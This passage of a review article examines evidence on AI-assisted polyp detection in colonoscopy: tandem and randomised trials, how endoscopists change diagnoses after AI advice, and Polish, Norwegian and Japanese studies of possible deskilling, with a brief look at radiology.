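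AI marks can raise $r$, but they cannot help detect an adenoma that the camera never shows. If an endoscopist exposes 85 of 100 adenomas and recognises 80% of those, they find 68 and miss 32. Even if the AI marked every exposed adenoma and the endoscopist accepted every mark, 15 would still go undetected. *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* suggests that incomplete exposure may be the main cause of missed polyps.

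### Examining the same patient twice

In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, and the miss rate is the share of all detected adenomas that were found only in the second. In a well-known trial of this kind, published in 2022, Michael Wallace and colleagues randomised patients to have the examination with AI either first or second. *Third Eye?*, a review of AI in endoscopy, reports that the miss rate was 15.5% when the first examination used AI and 32.4% when it did not. The reduction was in lesions of 5 mm or less and in flat ones, which are easy to overlook. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* reports that an earlier tandem trial found miss rates of 13.9% with AI and 40.0% without it.

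This design somewhat overstates AI's benefit. Patients who had AI in the first examination had the second without it, so the second examination found a smaller share of the first one's misses than in the other group, where it used AI. If the two examinations find adenomas independently, Wallace's figures imply that endoscopists found about 62% of adenomas without AI and 77% with it. AI would then have reduced misses from 38 to 23 per 100 adenomas, a 40% reduction rather than the 52% suggested by the published rates.

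On the same assumption, at least 15 of those 38 misses were recognition misses, because the marks can directly improve only recognition. The other 23 could be recognition or exposure misses. The calculation leaves out adenomas that stayed behind a fold in both examinations, so the true number of exposure misses is probably higher. Endoscopists may also behave differently in a second examination because they know it is meant to find what the first one missed.

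### What the extra detections are

Most trials examine each patient once and compare the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. Compared with colonoscopy without AI, detection was 26% higher with Olympus's ENDO-AID, 18% higher with CADEYE and 15% higher with GI Genius.

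Several recent trials found no such gain. In a trial in German private practices, where all ten endoscopists had more than ten years' experience, the detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*). Hsu, Kuo and colleagues randomised 1,356 people at Taiwanese centres that already found many adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, 2026). Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people whose stool test had shown hidden blood, and tiny adenomas accounted for the rise. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues report that several trials in ordinary practice, including their own, did not reproduce the earlier gains (*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a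 negative pragmatic trial*, 2024).

*Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises a trial with 1,373 participants that also found almost identical adenoma detection with and without AI (54.7% and 53.9%). But endoscopists using AI found sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, in more patients (9.0%, compared with 6.0% without AI). Endoscopists who had done at least 10,000 colonoscopies did not find more of these lesions with AI, perhaps because they already recognised most of those that came into view.

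The extra adenomas found with AI are mostly small. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early trial by Alessandro Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share found to have one of 6 to 9 mm from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to contain cancer or develop it soon. AI also leads endoscopists to remove more harmless tissue. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which never become cancerous.

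Patients of endoscopists with high adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, but this doesn't show that raising the rate with AI protects patients. A letter from Oxford researchers, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), argues that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the bowel. AI raises the rate by pointing out small adenomas already in view, without exposing more of the lining. An endoscopist using AI could therefore reach a good detection rate and still miss large adenomas hidden behind folds.

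No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an American analysis of more than three million colonoscopies, which found fewer cancers after colonoscopy in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. But much besides AI changed between the two periods, and the recent patients have had less time to develop cancer. A large randomised trial called ACCEPT should provide better evidence.

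### Changing a diagnosis after AI advice

Once a polyp is in view, the endoscopist has to judge what it is. Reverberi and colleagues, whose reliance counts appeared earlier, had 10 expert and 11 less experienced endoscopists classify 504 lesions from video clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and later with it. The clips already had a box around each lesion, so the experiment did not test how well endoscopists expose or detect lesions.

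Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. If endoscopists would otherwise classify a lesion correctly 75% of the time, they would do so 91% of the time with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. The endoscopists were thus better at accepting correct advice than at resisting wrong advice, though they did some of both.

Reverberi and colleagues believe that the endoscopists weighed their own diagnosis against the AI's according to how reliable each seemed. The AI's apparent confidence strongly affected how often they switched to its answer, but their own confidence made less difference. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched in 70% of cases if they had been very unsure of their own diagnosis and in 60% if they had been very sure. Yet their unaided diagnoses were correct 64% of the time when they were very unsure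 and 85% when they were very sure. They may have given their own confidence too little weight, or no longer felt as sure when they saw the clip again at least two weeks later.

AI advice helped the less experienced endoscopists more, multiplying their overall odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.61, compared with 1.15 for experts. Wrong advice reduced the experts' odds more, multiplying them by 0.45, compared with 0.63 for the less experienced. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious, and would rather accept a false "adenoma" than leave a real one in place. The results fit this explanation, because AI raised the experts' sensitivity but not their specificity.

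### Adenoma detection in Poland when the AI was off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether endoscopists who regularly use AI find fewer adenomas without it. Four Polish centres introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the examination date. The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

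| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Recorded detection of the most dangerous lesions did not fall. Endoscopists found the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and found cancers in six patients before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

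If the fall is real, it affects how to read other trials. In the two later rows, detection was about three points higher with AI than without it, but still three points lower than the same endoscopists achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because using it on some patients made the endoscopists worse at examining the others without it.

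### Other explanations for the Polish result

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the endoscopists' skill had not changed. The statistical adjustment could correct only for recorded differences between patients, and the reason for the examination was missing in 37% of cases.

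The result with AI on makes this explanation more plausible. If the endoscopists had lost only their unaided skill, AI should have kept detection at or above the original 28.4%, but it reached only 25.3%. If instead the endoscopists were unchanged and ENDO-AID gave its usual 26% boost, a rate of 25.3% with AI would mean about 20% without it, close to the 22.4% the study found. A change in patients could therefore account for all three rows of the table. So could a decline in care that persisted when the AI was on, for example if endoscopists had begun to inspect the bowel faster. Withdrawal times would help to distinguish the two, but the researchers did not have them.

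Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to be followed by a lower one in the next.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole lining. Such a shift could be useful, since exposure is the part that the software cannot do. But it should have raised detection when the AI was on, and the Polish figures show no sign of that. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out in a neighbouring letter that current devices do not warn endoscopists when they have left part of the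 lining unseen. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

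| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so a lasting loss somewhat smaller than the one seen in Poland remains possible.

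The two studies measured different things, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

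In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in the Polish arrangement, the endoscopists worked both with and without AI during the same period. Their detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Those who started with high detection rates improved, and the others did not change significantly. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. Ordinary learning over three years could also have hidden a modest loss of skill.

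The Oxford letter notes that endoscopists in the Japanese study found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial lesions. If distraction explained the difference in invasive cancers, endoscopists using AI would have missed more than half of those they would otherwise have found. That is hard to believe, because these cancers are often large and conspicuous. The study did not randomise patients, so more patients with cancer may have gone to the rooms without AI.

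The three studies make it plausible that regular AI use can reduce unaided detection, but they do not prove it. The drop in detection in the Polish study has too many other possible causes, and neither later study reproduced it.

### What a loss of unaided skill would cost

Automation bias affects a reader while the AI's answer is on the screen. A loss of skill would remain when the AI is off, and would also reduce what the reader can add when the AI is on. In the mammography example of 70 cancers, the AI finds 56 and the reader adds 5.7 of the 14 that the AI misses.

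Suppose the reader's unaided detection fell by a fifth, about the relative size of the Polish decline, and by the same proportion for every kind of cancer. The reader alone would find about 42 cancers instead of 52.5. With AI, a reader who accepted all its correct marks would find 60.5 instead of 61.7. The AI would hide most of the loss because it would find most of the cancers the reader newly missed. A programme that tracked only its overall detection rate would see a fall of 2% and could easily take it for chance. The full loss would appear only when the software failed, or when an update or a new machine made it less accurate.

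A less skilled reader may also be worse at judging the AI's marks, and so accept more false ones or dismiss more correct ones. In colonoscopy, a further danger is that endoscopists become less careful about exposing the lining, which the AI cannot compensate for.

Trainees could be especially vulnerable, since they may never acquire the unaided skill. In a Chinese trial listed in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, novices missed 18.8% of adenomas with AI and 43.7% without it, while experts without AI missed 27.0%. A novice can therefore perform about as well as an expert while depending heavily on the software. But early use of AI does not necessarily prevent learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better in independent practice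 than those who trained without it, though the study had only six endoscopists.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. No one knows whether such practice preserves skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

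### The missing evidence in radiology

Radiology has no comparable study of unaided performance before and after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for such studies across medical specialties up to August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review on ultrasound, found none in that field and notes that the concern comes from reader studies of other kinds of imaging.

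In the closest mammography result, an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. That is a change in effort during a single experiment, and it could disappear once readers know they will get no help. The experiments in which radiologists missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked also measured an immediate effect of the AI's answer, not a lasting loss of ability.

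Screening programmes could collect the missing evidence fairly easily if their radiologists record a decision before seeing any AI output, as in GEMINI and AI-STREAM. A programme could then compare those first decisions with later cancer diagnoses each year to see whether unaided sensitivity was falling. It would still need occasional sessions in which radiologists know that AI won't check the scans afterwards, because those who expect a check may read less carefully without having lost any skill.
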